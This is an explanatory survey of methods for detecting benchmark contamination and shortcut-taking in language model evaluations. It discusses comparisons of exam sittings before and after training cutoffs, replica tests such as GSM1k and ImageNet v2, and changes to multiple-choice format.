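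*The Price of Thinking* (2026) reports a more direct sign of memorization. At a low effort setting, Anthropic's Sonnet model answered two AIME 2025 problems correctly with only about ten tokens of output each, too few to contain any working. On the problems at the same positions in AIME 2026, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens. This suggests that Sonnet recalled the two 2025 answers, but two cases give little indication of how much memorization raised its overall score.

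### The German medical licensing exams

The most detailed recent comparison of exam sittings is Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*. They worked with the institute that sets the exams and tested 13 models on 7,485 questions from 24 exam papers, dated 2019 to 2024. Half the papers were from M1, the first state exam, which covers basic science and which students take after their second year. The other half were from M2, a clinical exam they take after their fifth. Every question has five options, and the models had to answer with a single letter.

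These questions are harder to find online than those of the AIME. They are mainly available through paid exam-preparation services, although students may have copied some into their study materials. The institute also provided the share of students who answered each question correctly, based on 119,878 exam sittings.

#### Scores from one sitting to the next

The best models scored almost the same on every sitting. On questions without images, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 98.9% and 100% on the 12 M1 papers and between 98.1% and 100% on the M2 papers. GPT-5.4 ranged from 98.9% to 100% on M1 and from 96.5% to 100% on M2. Kimi K2.5, an open model, varied more on M2, from 93.1% to 98.6%.

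Such stable scores are weak evidence against contamination because of the ceiling effect. Gemini and GPT-5.4 also have cutoffs later than all 24 exams, so their training data could include any of them.

Cirkel and colleagues also checked whether models did better on older exams, which have had more time to spread online. For each model, they calculated the correlation between an exam's place in the series and the model's score on it. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores fell with every newer exam, and 0 would mean there was no trend. The correlations ranged from −0.59 to +0.36 on M1 and from −0.34 to +0.32 on M2, with no consistent direction.

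The most negative correlation, for GPT-5.4 on M1, is close to the usual significance threshold for 12 exams. But the study calculated 26 such correlations, so about one of that size would be expected by chance. GPT-5.4's best and worst M1 scores also differ by only about three questions.

#### The test at the cutoff

Only three of the models have a published training cutoff between two of the exams. Both versions of gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, have a cutoff of June 2024, and Google's Gemma 3 has one of August 2024. The training data for all three could include the spring 2024 exams but not the October ones. Seven of the other ten models have no published cutoff.

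The table shows how the three models' scores changed from spring to autumn 2024 on questions without images, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Change on M1 | Change on M2 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | −0.22 (−4.32 to +3.79) | −1.03 (−6.14 to +4.04) |
| gpt-oss 120B | −0.14 (−3.57 to +3.21) | −3.35 (−7.24 to +0.14) |
| Gemma 3 | −0.86 (−7.84 to +6.08) | −2.80 (−9.66 to +4.01) |

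All six scores fell, but every interval includes zero. Cirkel and colleagues write that the intervals include zero "comfortably", but that is not true of gpt-oss 120B on M2, whose interval extends only to +0.14. On its own, this result looks like a possible post-cutoff drop.

To find out whether the autumn exam was harder, the researchers looked at models that could have seen both exams. On M2, GPT-5.4's score fell by 3.76 points on the autumn exam, Claude Opus 4.6's by 2.62 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 2.26. All three models have cutoffs in 2025, so a lack of exposure to the autumn exam cannot explain the drops.

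Comparing the two groups gives what economists call a difference in differences. The change in gpt-oss 120B's score combines any effect of difficulty with any loss of a contamination advantage. The change in GPT-5.4's score should reflect only difficulty, so subtracting it leaves the part due to contamination:

−3.35 − (−3.76) = +0.41 points

After this correction, gpt-oss 120B did slightly better on the unseen exam than expected, so there is no sign of contamination. The calculation assumes that a harder exam lowers both models' scores by the same number of points. This is doubtful when one model starts much closer to 100% than the other.

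Some of the published figures also conflict. GPT-5.4's reported change of 3.76 points is larger than the 3.46-point range of its M2 scores on questions without images, which lay between 96.54% and 100%. Gemini's reported fall of 2.26 points is larger than the 1.90 points between its best and worst scores. The changes for these two models may include questions with images, which would make them a poor match for the gpt-oss result. Claude's figures do not have this conflict. Compared with Claude, gpt-oss 120B fell by 0.73 points more than expected, which is still far too little to distinguish from chance.

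The test is therefore evidence against a large contamination effect, but not against one of a few points, because each sitting has only about 270 questions without images and only one sitting comes after the three cutoffs. The result also cannot be applied to public exams, because restricted access may be why contamination was low.

#### Questions that are hard for people and for models

Student results are of limited use in correcting for difficulty. Across questions without images, the correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for models was only 0.32 on M1 and 0.33 on M2, where 1 would mean that the questions had the same order of difficulty for both. The correlation may be low partly because the models got most questions right, which leaves little variation to compare.

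But students and models also struggled with different questions. On the 128 M1 questions that at most 30% of students got right, GPT-5.4 scored 99.2%. Of the 323 M2 questions that at least two of the top models got wrong, only 40 were among the hardest for students, who on average answered 63% of the 323 correctly.

To see what set these questions apart, the researchers showed small samples to five of the models. The models described the M2 questions that were harder for them as asking for the right next step in a realistic situation, sometimes with a legal or ethical element, and those that were harder for students as more often requiring recognition of a specific disease or recall of a standard treatment. Cirkel and colleagues treat this only as a rough impression because no human experts checked it.

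MathArena's adjustment, which is based on student results, may be too large or too small, because an exam year that is harder for students isn't necessarily harder for models. Results from other models that could have seen both exams are probably a better guide to the difference in difficulty, as long as those models are similar in ability to the model being tested.

Images made a much larger difference than the exam date. On M1, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.3% on questions without images and 82.5% on questions with them, a gap of 16.8 points. The gap was 2.3 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 7.4 for GPT-5.4 and 48.3 for Mistral Large 3, compared with 6.9 for students. On M2, the gaps were smaller for most models, perhaps because the case description often gives enough information to answer without the image. The stable scores across sittings apply only to text questions, so they do not show that the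 models can handle the whole exam equally well.

### The Japanese medical exam of 2019 and 2025

Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, compared two editions of Japan's national medical exam that are six years apart. They gave four models 393 questions from 2019 and 400 from 2025, with web search turned off. The counts of correct answers they report give these scores:

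| Model | Reported cutoff | 2019 exam | 2025 exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 98.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 95.9% | 96.3% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The models could also have been trained on questions from the 2025 exam, although Liu and colleagues state that none had prior access to it because the health ministry published the official questions and answers on April 28, 2025, after all four cutoffs. Japan normally holds the exam in February, and candidates and preparatory schools can discuss the questions online from then on. Claude Opus 4.1 has a March cutoff, so its training data could include some of them. The other three cutoffs are earlier than February, but all four models came out in July or August 2025, so post-training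 could have included the exam.

There is no sign of this in the scores. Claude did no better on the 2025 exam than the other models, and the change in its score from the 2019 exam to the 2025 exam was similar to theirs.

The 2025 exam was also somewhat easier, which could have hidden a drop in accuracy after the training cutoff. The share of questions that at least 90% of students answered correctly was 59.5%, compared with 50.6% in 2019. A simple correction is to weight each model's 2025 accuracy on easy, moderate and difficult questions by the 2019 proportions. This lowers the 2025 scores by about half a point at most, so the easier exam does not explain why they stayed level.

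With about 400 questions per exam, the 95% interval for each difference extends nearly 3 points in either direction. These results rule out a large drop, but the scores are again so high that memorization could raise them only slightly.

### Other exams across several years

Two other recent comparisons also found no consistent drop. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) found no difference between exam years for four models, after adjusting for subject, language and the presence of figures. But all four models got the same 48% of the questions right in both languages, so only about half of the questions could reveal a difference. On *ORQA* (2026), a set of questions about professional work, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions whose sources appeared after their cutoff as on earlier ones. For GPT-5.4, there were only three such later questions,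 too few for any conclusion about that model.

In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) estimated how far six models had been exposed to questions from the 2015, 2020 and 2026 editions of Poland's exams for medical and dental graduates. If the models had seen the older exams, the estimates should have been much lower for 2026. They were not, so the researchers concluded that contamination was limited. However, the best model's accuracy fell by about 30 points when they changed the format of the questions.

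Results were less uniform on India's JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) compared models' scores on the 2019 to 2024 exams with their scores on the May 2025 exam. GPT-5's score fell by 5.3 points, OpenAI o3's by 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 4.3, while the open models' scores rose by 0.2 to 1.9 points. If the new exam had been harder for all models, the open models' scores should have fallen too. The older exams may therefore have given the leading models a small advantage. But the 2025 set has only 190 questions, so for a model that scores around 80%, the standard error of the 2025 score alone is about 3 points.

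### How the wording of a question can hide a drop

These comparisons all assume that having seen the source of a question detectably changes a model's score. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Test of Time* by making two kinds of questions from the same mathematics and physics papers, which had appeared online between May 2023 and June 2025.

For the first kind, the language model o4-mini turned theorems from the papers into 1,643 problems that take at least five steps to solve. Zhang and colleagues gave these to eight models with different cutoffs. Accuracy was on average 2.2 points higher on problems from papers published after a model's cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 3.8. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the eight models' results as independent although all eight answered the same questions. The researchers cannot explain the rise,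 but suggest that more recent papers may contain easier results.

Zhang and colleagues made the other kind of question by removing words from the papers' abstracts and asking models to fill in the blanks. Accuracy on these questions was lower after the cutoff. On one set of papers, it fell by 3.8 points for GPT-4o-mini, 5.3 for Llama 3.1 405B and 3.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but none of these models was tested on the multi-step questions. For the three models tested on both kinds, accuracy fell by only 0.7 to 2.3 points, and Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these drops. The contrast between the two kinds of question is therefore less certain than it would seem from the larger drops.

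#### Tracing answers back to the training data

To confirm that a model can have seen a paper without showing a drop, the researchers used OLMo 2, whose training data are public. They chose 40 papers from those data and wrote one question of each kind about each paper. They then applied influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affects the probability of a given answer, to a sample of 10,000 documents.

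The source paper was the most influential document for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the multi-step problems. Part of this difference is expected, since a fill-in-the-blank question repeats most of the abstract. But the result shows that a paper can be in the training data and still have little influence on how the model answers a new problem based on it.

#### Rewriting existing problems

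Zhang and colleagues also had o4-mini rewrite 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of dated programming problems on which earlier work had found a clear drop in scores after the training cutoff. The rewrites changed the names, settings and test values but kept the method of solution the same. For instance, a problem about two numbers in an array became one about two weights in a list. When they tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the rewritten problems, they no longer found a clear drop.

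Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust post-cutoff drops, but it also supports the view that contamination caused the original drop. If the later problems had simply been harder, they should have stayed harder after rewriting, because the solutions did not change. More likely, the models had an advantage on the older problems because they recognized the wording. This explanation assumes that o4-mini kept the difficulty the same. The evidence also comes from only two models, whose results the researchers show in a graph without exact figures.

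Rewriting the questions did not always remove the post-cutoff drop. On questions about news events from Wikipedia, the drop for GPT-4o-mini shrank from 7.6 to 5.0 points. A model cannot know about an event that happened after its training ended, however the question is worded, so a drop on questions about recent facts may reflect missing knowledge rather than contamination.

#### Reading a drop or a stable score

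A drop in scores after the cutoff is good evidence of contamination only if the questions do not depend on recent facts and the evaluator can rule out a change in difficulty. If scores do not drop, the model may still have been trained on the material, as Zhang and colleagues themselves point out. The result shows at most that any such training did not noticeably raise the score on questions in that form.

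This matters most for benchmarks whose questions a language model has written or rewritten. The German and Japanese studies used the original exam questions, so rewriting cannot explain their stable scores. Their main weaknesses are the small number of questions and scores close to 100%.

An evaluator can separate some of these explanations by testing the model on both original and rewritten questions from before and after the cutoff. If accuracy drops after the cutoff only on the originals, the model has probably memorized the wording of the older questions. If it drops equally on both versions, the newer questions are probably harder or require knowledge the model lacks.

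## Newly written copies of old tests

Most benchmarks have no new edition each year. Researchers can instead write a replica test, which follows the recipe of the old test and aims at the same difficulty. They usually proceed in four steps:

- They go back to the original source of material and give the writers or labellers the original instructions.
- They measure how hard the new questions are for people and keep a set that matches the old one.
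- They keep the new test private until they have tested the models.
- They run every model on both tests with the same prompt and marking, and compare the two scores.

Chance explains part of any gap between scores on the original test and its replica, but only a small part when the tests have thousands of questions. A lower score on the replica can also mean that contamination or adaptive overfitting inflated the old score, or that the new test is harder.

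### The image replicas

This design follows *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, in which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) remade two image-recognition tests, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). Researchers had tuned models on both for almost ten years, so adaptive overfitting seemed likely.

For the new ImageNet test, the team collected photographs from Flickr, where the originals came from, and from about the same period. At least ten paid crowd workers judged whether each photograph showed the right object. The team measured difficulty by the share who said yes, called the selection frequency, and chose 10,000 photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals. The new CIFAR-10 test had 2,000 pictures.

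Every model scored lower on the new tests, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the models ranked in nearly the same order as on the original tests, and on CIFAR-10 the stronger ones lost less. The best model lost 2.9 points, while an older method that had scored 85.6% lost 12.5. Adaptive overfitting should produce the opposite pattern, because the later models had been tuned through more rounds on the same test. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive overfitting could still have inflated all the scores by a similar amount.

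A harder test would explain the pattern without any overfitting. To illustrate this, Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer follows the normal curve. If the new images are harder but equally varied, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount when measured in standard deviations. On this scale, 50% accuracy is 0, 84% is 1 and 98% is about 2. The best CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 2.14 to 1.70 and the older method from 1.06 to 0.62. Both lost about 0.45, although their losses in percentage points were very different.

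Small changes in how the team selected images had large effects on accuracy. The team also built two tests with clearer images from the same Flickr photographs. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the main replica, 3.2 points lower on the second test and 2.1 points higher on the third, which had the clearest images.

The drop was puzzling because workers had selected the images in the main replica slightly more often than the originals, 73% of the time against 71%. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to noise in the matching. With only about ten workers per image, an unclear image can get a high selection frequency by luck. Flickr has many unclear images, whereas the ImageNet images had already passed a quality check. A Flickr image with a selection frequency of 75% was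 therefore more likely to have reached it by luck than an ImageNet image with the same frequency.

When 40 new workers rated each image, the average was 80.7% for the replica and 85.2% for the original. After correcting for this difference, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop. Anyone who uses a noisy measure to match a replica to the original test should therefore measure the replica's difficulty again, with new people, after choosing the questions.

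### The reading replica

SQuAD is a reading test in which every answer is a string of words from a Wikipedia passage. Its F1 score, from 0 to 100, measures how much the model's words overlap with the reference answer. For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers write 7,938 new questions on 48 articles from the original list that SQuAD had not used. The workers' instructions and pay were nearly the same as for the original test. The team then ran more than 100 models that others had submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard on the new questions.

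The old and new scores differed by only 1.5 points on average, and by at most 2.7 points for 95% of the models. Years of competition on the same test had therefore caused little or no adaptive overfitting.

The team also had workers write questions on other kinds of text. Models' scores fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. The researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each test, and their own scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points, so the new questions were not much harder for people. A model can do as well on a replica as on the original and still do much worse on a different kind of text.

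### How Scale AI built GSM1k

The image and SQuAD replicas mainly tested for adaptive overfitting. A replica of a language-model benchmark can also reveal contamination. The best-known example is GSM1k, which the data company Scale AI wrote as a copy of GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), not the team behind *Test of Time*, describe it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

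Paid annotators in the United States looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a set number of steps. The team set these numbers to match how often each occurs in GSM8K. The problems could require only basic arithmetic, and annotators were not allowed to use chatbots. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the original answer, and the team discarded the problem if their answer differed from it. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a final audit. The team removed another 170 so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, which left 1,205. The project cost about $180,000.

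To check whether GSM1k matched GSM8K, the team asked 19 people to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k. This is the kind of fresh measurement the ImageNet replica needed, but it is imprecise because people solved only about 60 problems from each test.

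The researchers also tested two models whose training data predate GSM8K. One of them, GPT-2, solved less than 1% of the problems on either test, so its results could not show whether one test was harder than the other.

### Which models dropped

The standard prompt contained five solved problems from GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second prompt, whose examples came from elsewhere. The table shows some of their results, with accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points. A positive gap means a lower score on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

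| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap | Gap with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2 | 84.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
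| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 18.7 | 21.7 | −3.1 | 6.4 |

With the standard prompt, 17 of the 63 models scored significantly lower and two scored significantly higher, in the statistical sense. The standard error of a gap is 1 to 2 points for most models, so a small drop in one model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for patterns within families. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model did worse on GSM1k, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same tendency less strongly. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time showed little or no drop.

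Results with the second prompt weaken part of this finding. The Llama 3 8B gap shrank by more than half, and none of Mistral's own models had a significant drop. DeepSeek-Math, which had a rise with the first prompt, had one of the largest drops with the second. Its GSM8K score was 18.7% with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second, probably because the marking program had missed most of its correct answers with the first.

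### Whether GSM1k was simply harder

The best answer to this objection is that models with similar scores on GSM8K lost very different amounts on GSM1k. Math-Shepherd and Llama 3 70B both scored about 82% on GSM8K, but Math-Shepherd lost 7.2 points on GSM1k and Llama 3 70B lost 1.1. Phi-2 and Llama 2 70B both scored about 56% on GSM8K, but Phi-2 lost 6.3 points and Llama 2 70B lost 0.8. If GSM1k were harder for every model, both models in each pair would have lost similar amounts. The contrast also holds with the second prompt.

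*ConStat*, by Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), turns this comparison into a statistical test. It fits a curve to the scores of about 20 reference models on both tests, then uses the curve to predict a model's score on the old test from its score on the new one. Any excess over the predicted score counts as inflation. In the paper's example, a model that scores 60% on the new test should score 37% on the old one but scores 72%, an excess of 35 points. When Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately trained models on benchmark questions or rewordings of them, the method detected 98% of the cases. However, it cannot detect inflation that all the reference models share.

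The correction also fails if the new questions suit some models better than others. *ConStat* used GPT-4 Turbo to write most of its new questions, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) shows how machine-written text can distort a comparison. It tested two versions of a model on human and machine translations of GSM8K into Greek. The base model scored 95.6% on the human translations and 90.7% on the machine ones, while a version with further training scored 93.6% and 95.3%. The training material and the machine translations came from the same family of commercial models, so the retrained version had probably adapted to that family's style of Greek. GSM1k avoids this problem because people wrote its questions.

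In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) proposes also checking whether a simple program can be trained to tell GSM8K questions from GSM1k questions by their text alone. If it did much better than chance, it would reveal a difference that the human judges had missed. Braun also recommends that the creators of a benchmark set aside a random part of it before release. The two parts would then differ only by chance, as in most Kaggle competitions, so nobody would need to match their difficulty afterwards.

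### What caused the gaps

If models had memorized GSM8K questions, those with larger gaps between their scores on the old and new tests should also assign a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K questions. Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.36 between gap size and probability, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the models in the same order. The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would make the relationship much stronger, but the paper's other statistics fit the weaker correlation.

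This is modest evidence of memorization. A model may also assign a high probability to GSM8K questions because it trained on many similar word problems. Several models don't fit the pattern either:

- Mixtral 8x22B and its Instruct version assigned the lowest and highest probabilities of all, but had similar gaps.
- Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on individual solution steps, which may have passed on information about GSM8K solutions.
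- The Llemma models assigned high probabilities and had almost no gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination is probably only part of the explanation, and that developers may also have trained on similar material or chosen checkpoints by their GSM8K scores. A replica cannot separate these causes, because each can raise the old score more than the new one.

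Even the models with large gaps solved many new problems. Phi-2 got just over half of GSM1k right, about as many as the much larger Llama 2 70B. Its 6-point gap does not require much memorization. If Phi-2 had memorized one in eight GSM8K answers and solved the other problems at its GSM1k rate of 50.4%, it would have scored about 56.6% on GSM8K, which matches its actual score.

GPT-4o could already solve nearly all the problems, so the same amount of memorization would have raised its score by only 0.9 points, which is less than the standard error of its gap. The leading models may therefore have seen just as many of the questions. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this view because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of overfitting, and they doubt that the company cleaned the data for that model alone.

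GSM1k is less useful for testing newer models. Scale AI promised to publish it by June 2025 and now has a version on its *gsm1k* page on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. Models trained since then may have seen the new questions as well as the old ones.

### Published and new questions in medical genetics

*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tests models from late 2025 and early 2026 on 100 questions. Fifty come from a board-review book that Solomon published in 2022, and the investigators wrote the other 50. They gave every question, in English and in Turkish, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, and collected 1,000 answers.

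The models averaged 98.4% on the published questions and 97.0% on the new ones. Before the study, the researchers set an equivalence margin of 5 points in either direction. The difference was −1.4 points, with a 90% interval from −4.1 to +1.3, so the scores counted as equivalent. Scores in English (98.0%) and Turkish (97.4%) also counted as equivalent.

Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues treat the first result as limited evidence against strong contamination, and acknowledge that the margin is wide for models that make so few errors. The margin is too wide to test for contamination. If the published questions were as hard as the new ones, a model that had memorized none of them would score about 97%, and memorizing all 50 answers would add only 3 points, which is within the margin.

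The result also depends on very few questions. The models made 23 errors, all on 12 of the 100 questions. Five of the eight errors on published questions came from one question, which asks for the smallest human chromosome. The key gives chromosome 21, but the older teaching was 22. Without that question, the difference would be −2.4 points, with a 90% interval from about −4.5 to −0.3. The result would still meet the criterion, but the interval would no longer include zero.

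Testing five models in two languages does not solve this problem, because the extra answers are to the same 100 questions. At this error rate, narrowing the interval to 1 point on either side would take about 360 questions per group. Senior geneticists reviewed the new questions, but the study reports no human scores on either set to compare their difficulty. If the new questions were easier, that could have hidden a benefit from memorization.

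## Changing the format of exam questions

Evaluators can look for shortcuts by changing the format of existing questions and leaving the subject matter alone, which costs much less than writing a replica test. Each altered question can be compared with its original, so the paired analysis described earlier applies. If a model's original score came from knowledge of the subject, the model should do about as well in the new format, unless that format is harder in itself.

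The table takes a slightly reworded question from ARC, a collection of grade-school science questions, through the main changes.

| Change | What the model sees | Shortcut it tests for |
|---|---|---|
| None | What kind of energy comes from a radiator? A. heat, B. light, C. solar, D. electrical | |
| Reorder the options | The question, with A. electrical, B. heat, C. light, D. solar | Favouring a letter or a place in the list, or remembering the letter of the answer |
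| Relabel the options | The question, with 1. heat, 2. light, 3. solar, 4. electrical | Favouring a letter |
| Hide the question | Only the four original options | Clues in the options |
| Add distractors | The question, with E. chemical and F. nuclear added | Ruling out a few weak options |
| Replace the right option | The question, with A. none of the other answers, B. light, C. solar, D. electrical | Recognizing a familiar answer |
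| Ask for a free answer | Only the question | Any help from the options |

### Option order

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gave the radiator question to Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, with the answer options in four orders. The model answered A every time, so it was right only in the original order. A test that used only that order would have made the model appear to know the answer.

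Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found similar biases toward certain answer letters in 20 models of the time. In one experiment, they moved every right answer on MMLU to the same letter. Llama 30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% when the right answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores ranged from 60.9% to 74.2%.

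The researchers then removed the option letters to test whether the models were biased towards certain letters or certain positions in the list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 5.5 to 1.0 points, so its bias was mostly towards letters. Some other models were still biased towards certain positions.

Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, reported that all ten models they tested scored lower on MMLU after they shuffled the answer choices. However, they counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in both the original and the shuffled order. This score cannot exceed the original one, and it falls even for a model with no order preference, because a model that guesses correctly in one order will usually guess wrong in the other.

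Llama 3 70B Instruct, for example, fell from 80.3% to 75.3%. A model that knows 73.7% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 80.3% in one order and get 75.4% right in both orders. By the same calculation, guessing would account for about three quarters or more of the drop for each of the ten models.

*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models on MMLU and found that small changes, such as new option symbols or a different scoring method, moved some of them by up to eight places in the ranking. Shuffling the answer options in three subjects lowered Yi-6B's score by 8.3 points and raised Llama 2 13B Chat's by 6.0.

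Most of this early work took the most probable letter as the model's answer, rather than having the model write a response. *Look at the Text* (2024) pointed out that written answers might be less sensitive to the order of the options.

#### Reasoning models

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on the Law School Admission Test used by American law schools. On 1,037 older questions, shuffling the answer options changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.8 percentage points. GPT-5 got three questions wrong that it had answered correctly in the original order, and two right that it had missed. Shuffling also made no significant difference on 77 questions from April 2025, after the models' training cutoffs.

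The two smallest models switched between right and wrong on 25 to 30% of the older questions when the order changed, but their gains and losses nearly balanced. When the order stayed the same, one model gave the same answer in all five attempts on only 35% of the questions, and the other on 45%. Most of the switches were therefore probably random and not caused by the new order.

*Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found the opposite on GPQA Diamond, where changing the order of the options or the position of the right answer usually moved reasoning models' scores by more than 5 points. The results may differ because one exam is harder than the other. The best models in Ku's study scored 97 to 99%, and a model that has worked out the answer doesn't need to default to a particular letter. Reasoning therefore seems to have removed the weakness on questions where models are sure of the answer,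 but not on harder ones.

#### Averaging over orders

Evaluators can cancel a model's preference for a letter or position by asking each question several times with the options in different orders. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations are enough to put every option under every letter once. Zheng and colleagues average the probability that the model gives to each option's text across these rotations.

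Averaging the probabilities across orders would have corrected Phi-3-mini's answer to the radiator question. In the three rotated orders, the model gave "heat" probabilities of 44%, 44% and 32%, an average of 40%. It gave "light" 68% as option A but almost nothing in other positions, an average of 23%. The other two options averaged 19% each. "Heat" had the highest average even though it came second in each order.

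For models that write out their answers, evaluators can average the marks over orderings of the options that put the right answer in each position equally often. A model that always picks A then scores exactly 25% on a four-option exam, wherever the right answers originally were. But averaging does not remove clues in the wording of the options, because the wording moves with each option.

### Hiding the question

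To find such clues, evaluators show the model only the answer options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models this way on three benchmarks, and all 12 models scored well above chance. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, while the options-only version of Aristo scored 38% on similar science questions.

Some of these successes came from superficial clues. One question asked which object could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the wrong answer.

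More often, the models' written reasoning showed them recalling facts, ruling out false statements or guessing the missing question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the model chose the right answer, but only 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. Working out a missing question takes knowledge of the subject, so a high options-only score doesn't always mean the exam is badly written. This evidence depends on the written reasoning reflecting how the model reached its answer, which Balepur and colleagues could check only indirectly.

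#### A judges' exam in 2026

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) started with 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal-court judges and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone. Shown only the options for the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, slightly below the 25% expected by chance. But GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%, so removing the questions that one model can guess does not stop stronger models from guessing many of the others.

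A model can also score above 25% by favouring one letter. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% because it answered A 92% of the time, and A was right for 29% of the questions. Ovcharov took 400 questions and placed the right answer at A, B, C and D in turn, to separate such letter preferences from real clues. If a model ignores the content of the options, its four accuracies must add up to 100%, because each one is the share of questions for which it picks that letter.

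Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% when the right answer was A and 65.0% when it was D, so it strongly preferred the end of the list. It also used the text of the options, since its accuracies for the four letters added up to 143% and choosing by letter alone would give about 100%. GPT-5.6's accuracies added up to 201% and hardly depended on the letter. Sonnet's preference fits the explanation for the GPQA Diamond result, because a model that can't see the question is bound to be unsure.

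The clues in this exam depend partly on legal knowledge. For example, one question has the options "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions", and a model that knows the civil code can tell which wording comes from the law. But recognizing the wording is a narrower skill than applying the law to the question.

The exam has been public since July 2024, so the models could also have memorized it. When Ovcharov hid a wrong option and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to supply it, the model reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6% of cases. But it answered those questions no more accurately than the others, so memorization probably does not explain its score.

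An options-only score also does not show that a model uses the same clues when it can read the question. GPT-5.6 scored about 96% with the question and may have answered most of the exam as intended.

### Adding distractors

Adding answer options makes guessing less likely to succeed and may remove a clue to the answer. Aristo's eight-option test was an early example. The best-known current one is MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four. MMLU-Pro also leaves out questions that most models found easy, so a lower score on it than on MMLU is not due to the extra options alone.

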